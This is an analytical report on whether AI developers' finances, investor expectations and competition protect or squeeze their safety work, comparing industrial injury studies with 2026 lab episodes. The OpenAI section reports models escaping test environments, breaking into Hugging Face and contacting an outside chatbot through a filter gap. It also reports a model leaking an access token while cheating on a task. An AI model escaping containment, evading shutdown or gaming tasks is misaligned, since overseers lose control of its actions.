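The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things. Cohn and Wardlaw studied the market value of listed companies, whereas the Oregon study tracked whether organisations of all sizes stayed open. A local builder could survive for decades with a safety record that would worry a large manufacturer's shareholders. But together the studies leave it in doubt whether safety pays for itself, even for injuries that an employer can count and must partly pay for.

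### How well the evidence applies to AI

Injuries give an employer regular feedback, because a site with 1,000 workers has about 41 a year. Catastrophes caused by AI would give almost none. Suppose a developer's tests reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the developer stops testing, it still has a 90 percent chance of getting through the next five years without one:

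0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.90

Managers at an AI developer could easily conclude that its safety tests were a waste of money. This makes safety work easier to cut in a crisis than machine guards are, so a shortage of money may do more harm at an AI developer than the injury studies suggest. A rich developer could also more easily do too little safety work for years without noticing.

Employers bear much of the cost of workplace injuries, because insurance premiums rise after accidents, work stops, and people want higher pay for dangerous jobs. If an injury costs a company something like $99,000, the company has a reason to spend a windfall on preventing the next one. The worst AI harms would fall mainly on people outside the company, so extra money should do less for AI safety than it did for workplace safety. Recalls and hospitals fall between these two cases, because the people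 harmed are customers or patients. The evidence from injuries applies best to AI safety work that benefits the developer itself, such as making a model reliable for customers or protecting its own code.

These two differences suggest that a shortage of money hurts AI safety more than it hurts workers, and that a surplus helps AI safety less.

Safety can be a major expense in other industries. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company that Cohn and Wardlaw give as an example, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, equal to 7 percent of its total income. By contrast, Anthropic's safety compute costs so little compared with its cash reserves that a moderate fall in cash flow gives the company little reason to cut it.

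Delaying a release for testing may cost an AI developer more than the tests themselves. Factories face a smaller version of this problem when shutting down a faulty machine for repair stops production. Studies of debt and cash flow do not measure the pressure to avoid such delays well, because a rich company can face as much of it as a poor one.

Regulation also differs. Rose thought that close inspection might explain why profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, and the same may be true of nuclear plants. AI developers have much more freedom to decide which tests to run and when to release a model. They are large companies, but in this respect they may resemble the smaller airlines, whose safety varied with their profits. If so, strong or weak finances would affect their safety more than the results for large airlines imply.

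Some leaders and employees at AI developers care about preventing catastrophes whether or not it is profitable, and they might defend a safety budget that makes no financial sense. None of the industrial studies measured a similar motivation. But factory workers, pilots and nurses also have strong reasons to want safe workplaces, and safety at their employers still suffered when money ran short.

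## Do capital spending and investor expectations squeeze safety?

BP was making large profits when cost-cutting left a worn valve in place at Texas City, so financial pressure can threaten safety even at a company with plenty of money. An AI developer with large reserves can still face pressure from spending commitments, investors' expectations, and the revenue lost when a model is late.

### Fixed payments and falling revenue

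Suppose a company has revenue of 100, fixed compute payments of 80 and other costs equal to 10 percent of revenue. It has 10 left over. If revenue falls by 10 percent, the other costs fall to 9 but the compute payments stay the same, which leaves

90 − 80 − 9 = 1

The table adds a year of growth, and a bad year in which the company could cut its compute in line with revenue.

| Case | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Left over |
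|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue falls, compute fixed | 90 | 80 | 9 | 1 |
| Revenue falls, compute flexible | 90 | 72 | 9 | 9 |
| Revenue rises, compute fixed | 110 | 80 | 11 | 19 |

With fixed payments, a 10 percent fall in revenue removes 90 percent of the surplus, and a 10 percent rise nearly doubles it. A company that expects to grow therefore has good reason to sign fixed-payment contracts.

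After a bad year, managers look for savings in the costs they can still change, such as hiring, travel, research and safety work. Suppose safety makes up 1 of the 10 that the company spends on everything except compute. If all those costs fall by a tenth, safety drops to 0.9. To get its surplus back to 10, the company would have to save another 9, which is everything it still spends outside its compute contracts. No realistic round of cuts would save that much, so the safety budget may survive because cutting it would save too little to matter. As at Larkspur, managers would gain more by releasing the next model sooner.

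Anthropic has committed to large payments, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than a sixth of what it owes for purchases and leases in the year from October. Its prospectus states that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make its revenue steadier.

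Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in reserves after its share sale. If its revenue fell by 10 percent from the third-quarter rate, it would lose about $6.8 billion a year, so it could pay both its suppliers and its safety staff through several bad years. If it cut safety work before the reserves ran low, it would be doing so by choice, perhaps to protect its reported profit. OpenAI is much less able to absorb a fall in revenue, because it already relies on new funding to cover its daily costs.

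Research on taxes offers some evidence about how companies respond to a cost they cannot avoid. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in US state corporate taxes. In the year after a tax increase, injuries rose by 6 percent relative to workplaces in states where taxes had not changed, and by 9.4 percent relative to workplaces just across the state border. Tax cuts had no clear effect. If AI developers respond in the same way, a new cost would reduce safety, and removing that cost later would not restore it.

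The effect is surprisingly large for such small tax increases. They averaged 0.8 percentage points, so a company with $100 million of taxable profit in the state would have paid only $800,000 more. But even a small cost could matter a lot to managers trying to reach a profit target, and the effect was stronger at companies that barely met analysts' forecasts. Still, there were only 13 increases to study, so the estimate could easily be too high. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a tax holiday reduced injuries, so the finding that tax cuts had no benefit may not hold generally.

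### Forecasts to meet

Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and investors may react badly when a company misses one even slightly. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast. Managers who expect such a reaction have a strong reason to close even a small gap between profit and the forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used US injury records from 2002 to 2011 to look for signs that earnings expectations reduce workplace safety. They compared companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Earlier research had found that companies in the first group more often manage their results to reach the forecast. OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports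 that about one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second. The first group's rate was about 12 percent higher, and the difference remained between 5 and 15 percent after Caskey and Ozel controlled for other factors.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes two likely causes. Among companies that just met their forecasts, those that cut discretionary spending had more injuries, probably because they spent less on training and supervision. Those with higher output per worker also had more injuries, probably because people worked faster or longer. Similarly, managers at an AI developer could cut the testing budget, or keep it but give testers two weeks instead of six.

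The study was not an experiment, and a busy quarter could raise output and injuries and lift profit to the forecast without any manager deciding to neglect safety. But surveys suggest that many managers are willing to harm their company to reach a target. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and found that they would rather take actions that could damage the company in the long term than adjust their accounts in ways the rules allow. Of these executives, 78 percent would give up economic value for smoother earnings, and most thought outsiders cared more about earnings than about cash flow.

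This preference for earnings could make safety research easier to cut than data centre spending. A company usually deducts research spending from profit immediately but spreads the cost of a chip over several years. Suppose a developer expects to miss its profit forecast for the year by $100 million. Cutting safety research by $100 million would close the gap. If its chips last six years, it would have to cancel $600 million of chip purchases to raise this year's profit by the same amount. A hyperscaler under pressure to report higher profits could therefore cut research while it kept building data centres. A lab that rents its chips has less reason to cut research first, because rent also reduces profit immediately.

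The survey is more than 20 years old and covered financial reporting in general, so it cannot show how often today's AI developers cut safety work to reach a target. OpenAI does not publish quarterly results, though its investors also have expectations.

### A share price to live up to

A high share price makes it easy to raise money, but managers may struggle to deliver the results investors expect. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, Jensen (2005) warned managers not to let the price rise beyond what their results could justify. He meant shares priced at twice their true value or more. Managers of such a company can satisfy investors only by luck, and those who try to delay the fall in price may chase risky growth or misstate their results. Enron and WorldCom were two of his examples.

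Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. That is about 26 times a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors eventually expect a dollar of annual profit for every $25 of share value, Anthropic will have to earn

1,750 ÷ 25 = $70 billion a year

This is slightly more than its entire revenue at the third-quarter rate. The price could still be reasonable, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, according to Rijo's figures. But investors who paid this price are relying on years of rapid growth, and a long pause in releases would disappoint them.

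Nearly half of Anthropic's reserves came from selling shares at the high price that created these expectations. Those sales therefore increased both its ability to pay for safety work and its reasons to hurry.

### The market in October 2026

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on 29 October 2026, the day after it published quarterly results. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that it was the worst trading day in the company's history and erased $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4 percent.

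Missed forecasts fit these share price movements better than capital spending does. Alphabet and Amazon both reported lower revenue and earnings than analysts expected, while Microsoft beat its forecasts. Alphabet and Amazon also had negative free cash flow and Microsoft did not, but Amazon's shortfall was more than three times Alphabet's and its shares fell by less. Investors also worried that AI was taking users away from Google's search engine. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the results, also cites the European fine and the cost of building up chip inventory. With so many things happening at once, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to spending on data centres.

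Cutting safety work would not have helped Alphabet much. Search revenue grew by 12 percent to $63.4 billion, and analysts had expected 15 percent. Revenue a year earlier was therefore about $56.6 billion, and the shortfall was

56.6 × 1.15 − 63.4 = $1.7 billion

Anthropic's safety compute costs at most about $270 million a quarter. If Alphabet had been spending a similar amount and had stopped, the savings would have covered less than a sixth of the missing revenue, and investors would still have seen search slowing down. A new AI product that kept people using Google might have reassured them. The market reaction therefore gave Alphabet's managers a reason to release products faster, but little reason to save money on safety staff.

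The pressure could last for years. 王 reports that the credit-rating company S&P Global expects six large builders of data centres to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and expects their cash flow to recover only by about 2029. Until then, their managers will probably have to defend their spending on data centres to investors every quarter.

### What a delay costs

New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Those less than six months old accounted for over 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17.0 billion after a small upward revision from the first published figure of $16.8 billion. The revenue that depended on new models was therefore at least

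17.0 × 0.80 = $13.6 billion

or about $4.5 billion a month. If every one of those models had come out a month late, this is the revenue that would have been at risk.

Anthropic would have lost only part of this revenue. Most customers would have kept using the older model, and some would have put off work instead of cancelling it. The company was also short of compute, so if some customers had used less, it could have sold the freed capacity to others. If customers had spent 90 percent as much on older models, the month's delay would have cost $0.45 billion.

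Growth gives another way to estimate the loss. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, or about 13.6 percent a month. Suppose new models caused all of that growth, and a delay pushed all of it back by a month. Third-quarter revenue would then have been

17.0 ÷ 1.136 = $15.0 billion

so the delay would have cost $2.0 billion in that quarter. This probably overstates the effect on sales, because some of the growth came from customers finding more uses for models they already had. On the other hand, it leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. If they took 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue with them for a year, that would add almost $0.7 billion to the loss.

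One month of waiting could therefore cost as much as Anthropic's safety compute for half a year, or several times more. A lab has to pay for its chips whether or not customers are using them, so most of the lost revenue is also lost profit. The lab still gets some value from the idle chips if it can use them for research.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that either effect has been large so far. But Rijo reports that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point at which AI is dramatically speeding up its progress, as its safety framework defines it, and this could trigger extra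 safety rules.

Most of the cost of a delay depends on what rivals do. In an interview on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei compared AI progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles per hour and can now go at 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models "in the right way". Customers would still get better models faster than before, but a rival driving at 200 would soon be far ahead. If every developer drove at 90, customers would have no faster rival to switch to, so a delay would mostly postpone revenue rather than lose it.

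### Founders who hold the votes

Shareholders have less influence over managers they cannot remove. Anthropic says its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a special share. A trust elects most of its directors. Founders also control Alphabet and Meta through shares that carry extra votes. These founders could in principle accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, and outside investors could not dismiss them for it.

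This protection works only if the founders want to use it. A founder who cares more about winning the race than shareholders do can spend the shareholders' money on larger training runs and ignore their complaints. Even a cautious founder has reasons to watch the share price, because staff own shares and the company may need to sell more of them. Founder control did not stop Alphabet's shares from falling in October, and it would not stop employees from leaving if their shares lost half their value. Amodei said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*, 2026). The founders' votes make it easier for him to keep that promise than it would be for most chief executives, but nobody outside the company can make him keep it. The trust is a limited check, since Mowshowitz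 reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule it if employees agree.

Company buyouts offer some evidence on whether freedom from the stock market helps safety. In a buyout, a private equity firm buys a whole company and takes it off the market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces at 244 listed US companies that were bought out with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injuries per worker fell by 11 to 15 percent between the four years before a buyout and the four years after. Inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations, so the companies had probably not just stopped reporting injuries.

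The fall in injuries is more striking because buyouts usually load a company with debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw had found that debt goes with more injuries. Injuries fell less where the debt was larger, but something else about the buyouts outweighed it. One possible reason is that managers no longer had to please the market every quarter. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, and did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. A former executive at a private equity firm said that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

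Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The sample of private companies was small, and listed companies differ from private ones in many ways. The new owners also monitored operations more closely, which could have improved safety even if managers looked no further ahead. Anthropic's founders, like private equity owners, have the votes to take a long view, but their company's shares trade every day, and their special share gives them no claim on the company's profits.

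Coal mining is a closer parallel to going public. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed US mines as their ownership changed between private and listed companies. When a listed company bought a mine, or the mine's owner went public, violations that could lead to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57 percent. Deaths rose about fourfold compared with the sample average. The mines also produced 13 percent more coal per hour of work. Following the same mine over time rules out differences in geology or size as explanations, but only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, so the results depend on a small group of companies.

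The whole increase in risk came in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers of listed companies take chances in a downturn to make their results look better. If the same is true of AI, a newly listed lab could avoid trouble while its revenue is soaring, but would face pressure to take more risks when growth slows.

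Other studies suggest that stock market scrutiny makes companies safer. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and linked this to closer attention from the media and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies covered by more analysts had fewer injuries, spent more on safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it.

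Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what outsiders can see. Companies have to record injuries, so reporters and analysts can ask about them. The coal mines became more dangerous mainly through hazards that seldom cause an accident, and investors are much less likely to notice those. Catastrophic AI risks are more like those hazards. Journalists watch Anthropic and Alphabet closely and would report a serious incident within hours, but they are unlikely to find out that a team dropped a test nobody had promised to run.

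### Permission to earn less

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation addresses the concern that directors might feel legally obliged to put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that the directors' wider duties may conflict with the company's financial interests and reduce the value of its shares, so an investor who bought shares in November cannot easily complain that the company spent money on safety.

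Public-benefit status permits directors to spend money on safety but doesn't require them to, and the duty it imposes sets no minimum. Directors of an ordinary company also have wide freedom to decide what is good for the business, so the status adds less than it might seem to. Microsoft's board, for example, could approve a large safety team on the grounds that it protects the company's reputation. Public-benefit status matters most when there is no business case, such as if Anthropic wanted to withdraw a profitable model because of a danger to people who will never be its customers.

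Listing does not remove this duty, but it puts millions of shares in the hands of people who may care only about the price. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect this to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. It is too early to know whether that commitment will hold.

### An accident would cost shareholders too

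Investors have a financial reason to want some caution, because a serious accident could destroy far more value than a delay. Suppose an accident would wipe out a tenth of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value, or $175 billion. A month of extra testing that costs $0.45 billion is worth paying for if it reduces the chance of the accident by at least

0.45 ÷ 175 = 0.26 percentage points

If the month costs $2.0 billion, the tests have to reduce the chance by about 1.1 percentage points. A well-informed shareholder could reasonably support the delay in either case.

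But nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, while managers can see the lost revenue within weeks. Many executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues were willing to give up value they knew about, so they would probably be even more willing to give up value they could only guess at. Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

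The cost of accidents does restrain managers when it comes quickly and the company has to pay it. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, in industries with strong unions, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. AI developers could face similar costs if large customers refused to buy models without an outside safety test. A developer that skipped the test would then lose sales in the same quarter that its managers were trying to meet the forecast.

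## What have AI developers done when money was short or plentiful?

AI developers have closed safety teams while holding tens of billions of dollars, and stopped training models while burning billions. If spare cash protects safety work, developers should cut it mainly when money is short. But wealthy developers should cut it too if pressure from rivals, commitments and investors reduces safety work regardless of a company's finances. Ten episodes since 2022 have enough of a public record to compare, though some records are thin.

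### Microsoft's ethics team

Microsoft had about $100 billion in cash and short-term investments when it closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had roughly 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the remaining members while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company.

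If each member cost $500,000 a year, Microsoft's team cost $15 million a year at its largest. The company had enough in reserve to fund the team at that size for more than 6,000 years, so it did not close the team for lack of money.

Microsoft's stated reason was that the work was moving into the product teams, and that its total investment in responsible AI was growing. A recording of a meeting after the reorganisation suggests another reason. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that top executives were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure had not changed. Microsoft had a lot of revenue to gain by moving fast. It told investors that every 1 percent of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. That is more than 130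 times the cost of the team at its largest.

The staffing figures since then partly support Microsoft's account. Natasha Crampton, who ran its Office of Responsible AI, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later the company counted more than 400, over half of them full time. These totals include people who work on fairness and privacy, so they are a poor measure of how many people test models for catastrophic dangers.

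A company can also employ more safety staff and still lose the people most likely to object to a particular product. Microsoft's ethics team had suggested blocking the names of living artists in Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without this block. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

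### Two closures at Meta

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms from the company's products, in a quarter when its free cash flow was only about $0.2 billion. Fortune's *Meta axes responsible innovation team downside to products* (2022) describes a group of around two dozen, including engineers and ethics specialists. Meta said it was still committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of the staff, but did not guarantee all of them new jobs. Meta dispersed another team when its cash flow was strong.

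In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked on preventing harm from its AI systems. By then its quarterly free cash flow had recovered to $13.6 billion. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that most of the team went to the division that builds generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

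Meta could easily have afforded both teams. Even in 2022 it had more than $40 billion in reserves, and two dozen people at $500,000 each would have cost $12 million a year, or 0.03 percent of those reserves. The size of the 2023 team is not public, but 100 people at the same pay would have cost less than 0.1 percent of Meta's reserves, which had grown to about $61 billion.

Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget two possible explanations for Meta's 2023 decision. The team may have contributed too little to revenue, or the company may have wanted its members closer to the engineers. Both could be true. A safety specialist inside a product team may spot a problem earlier, but works for a manager who has a product to launch.

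Meta has not published a headcount like Microsoft's, so it is hard to tell how its safety staffing has changed since. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. These mostly cover changes to apps such as Instagram, so the plan is weak evidence of how carefully Meta tests its most capable AI models.

### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 when it paused some of its research. In July, some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI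 also put its largest planned run on hold, and wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The new monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of monitored use. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute.

OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into its new secure environments first, while much other work waited. Two years earlier, when its losses were far smaller, it had reportedly refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips.

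The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help answering a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown, one of the improved safeguards OpenAI had paid for, failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing a run.

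OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the training run that had produced the escape. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

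A rough calculation puts the pauses in proportion. OpenAI was burning about $13.8 billion a quarter, or $0.15 billion a day. Counting the second pause from its announcement on 25 September, the two lasted about 20 days in total. If they had set back the whole business by that long, the extra cash burned would have been

20 × 0.15 = $3 billion

The true figure is probably much lower, because ChatGPT and some research kept running. But the calculation leaves out sales that OpenAI lost to rivals because its new models came later.

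Several explanations are possible besides a willingness to pay for safety. OpenAI may simply have followed its safety framework, which already required it to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had set suitable safeguards. It had early evidence that its Astra model might be that capable. If so, OpenAI still chose to keep the rule after it had become expensive.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another of its models had published a researcher's access token on the internet while trying to cheat on a task, and containing such models would help protect the company's own secrets.

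Politicians were also pressing AI developers to slow down, and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack. But President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

A shortage of chips could have made the pauses cheaper, since OpenAI can use some of the computing power it saves on training to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. This explanation fits the September pause better than the earlier one, which OpenAI announced weeks before the subscription freeze.

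The pauses are evidence against the idea that a lab must be financially comfortable before it will accept large safety costs. But they came after embarrassing public failures, and less profitable airlines have also responded strongly to crashes. The pauses are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would protect research that gets little public attention and concerns dangers that have not yet appeared.

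### The listing OpenAI postponed

On 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment". He also spoke of needing to make decisions that are not obviously in shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

OpenAI had been leaning towards a 2027 listing for months before Altman gave this reason. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, describes the earlier explanations. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Before that, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Market conditions were another worry, because SpaceX's shares had risen after its June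 offering and then dropped quickly. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, also cites OpenAI's growing losses and infrastructure costs.

One argument for taking Altman at his word is that OpenAI needs cash, and a listing would have raised some. It also had good sales figures to show. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 20 percent between June and July. On this view, the company gave up money to concentrate on safety.

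But OpenAI could still ask private investors for money, and it later sought $20 billion from them. If it was going to wait for a better price anyway, it gave up nothing by citing safety. Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that money mattered. Dario Amodei called for slower AI development the day after Altman's interview, but Anthropic, which had much stronger finances, still went public two months later. The two chief executives may also have weighed their shared fears about safety differently.

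Weak finances and unsteady markets therefore explain the original delay better than safety concerns do. Safety concerns may have helped make a likely delay definite, since the summer's incidents would have been awkward to explain to new shareholders.

Staying private could still help OpenAI's safety work, since the study of coal mines found that they became more dangerous under listed owners. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that Altman was happy to do that work "as a private company". But postponing a listing does not fund safety research, and it leaves OpenAI dependent on private investors for longer.

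### Anthropic's weaker promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped this promise in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion from investors. Its new safety policy still provides for a delay, but only if the company thinks it is ahead of other developers and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The company also promises to publish regular reports on risk.

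Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure. His argument has some merit, because a cautious lab that stops alone may lose its influence over the technology without making the world much safer.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that removing the fixed limits that would trigger a halt could let danger rise gradually without ever reaching a point where the company has to stop. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals carry on, because pausing is expensive then, and Anthropic gave up the promise for exactly that situation. Mowshowitz read October's prospectus as also making slowing down depend on rivals.

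Anthropic was not short of money, so this episode counts against the idea that a cash buffer protects safety. The timing is weak evidence that the new investors caused the change, because Anthropic had raised money several times in the previous year and almost any change of policy would have come close to a funding round. Competition, the reason Kaplan gave, is enough to explain the decision.

### Anthropic's costly precautions

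Anthropic has also accepted costs for safety since February. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Dianne Penn, an executive, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company has told investors that safeguards against model theft delayed frontier training by more than a month. If such a delay also held up new models by a month, the company could lose between $0.45 billion and $2.0 billion in sales, based on its size in the third quarter.

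Over the summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test environment. In response, the company moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meta, which was also rich, had moved its responsible AI staff into product work three years earlier.

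Commercial motives, including Anthropic's shortage of compute, could explain some of this. Businesses will not trust a supplier whose models attack strangers' computers.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August, Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause training on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI, the poorer lab, therefore paused while Anthropic carried on. But the labs had different problems to fix, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic's had been given internet access by mistake.

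### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was burning about $1 billion a month in mid-2025, according to Bloomberg. That July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a short report the following month.

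SpaceX, a richer company, bought xAI in February 2026. Soon afterwards, an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, and another said that Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship. Both were mostly describing the time before the merger. SpaceX's share offering in June brought in far more money, but there are no public figures for xAI's safety staff or safety compute before or after the merger. Such figures would have been useful because Musk ran the company throughout, so a change in its safety spending would have been easier to link to money than at most developers.

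Safe Superintelligence is unusual because it has raised money without having to sell products. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and the founders said their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, which would cover OpenAI's cash burn for less than three weeks, but Safe Superintelligence has no customers to serve. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the gap in research compute between his company and the big labs was smaller than the totals suggest, because the big labs use so much of their compute on products.

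The company has published very little about its research, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spends on making AI safe and how much on making it more capable. Its investors will also eventually expect a return, so it cannot operate without customers indefinitely. Sutskever has said that the company might release AI gradually instead of waiting until it has built superintelligence.

### Ten episodes compared

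An episode in the table supports the buffer if a company with plenty of money protected its safety work, or if a company short of money cut it. An episode supports the squeeze if a company cut or weakened safety work it could easily afford.

| Episode | Money at the time | What happened to safety work | Which view it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | About $100 billion in reserves | Closed a team that once had 30 people | Squeeze |
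| Meta, September 2022 | $0.2 billion of free cash flow in the quarter, large reserves | Closed a team of about two dozen | Neither clearly |
| Meta, November 2023 | $13.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter | Dispersed a team into product and infrastructure groups | Squeeze, weakly |
| OpenAI's pause announced in August 2026 | Burning about $13.8 billion a quarter | Stopped some training and added monitoring | Neither |
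| OpenAI's pause, September–October 2026 | The same | Stopped its most advanced training and delayed a model | Neither |
| OpenAI's listing decision, September 2026 | The same | No direct effect | Neither |
| Anthropic's policy change, February 2026 | Raised $30 billion that month | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Squeeze |
| Anthropic's precautions, June–September 2026 | $131.9 billion in reserves by the end of September | Limited a release and moved engineers to security | Buffer, weakly |
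| xAI, 2025–26 | Burning $1 billion a month, then part of SpaceX | Little known | Neither |
| Safe Superintelligence, since 2024 | About $3 billion raised, no products | Little known | Neither |

The ten episodes support the squeeze more than the buffer, but the pressure came mostly from competition. Microsoft wanted to beat Google, and Anthropic did not want to stop while its rivals continued. None of the episodes clearly shows a company cutting safety work to meet a compute commitment or a profit forecast.

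### Why these cases cannot settle the question

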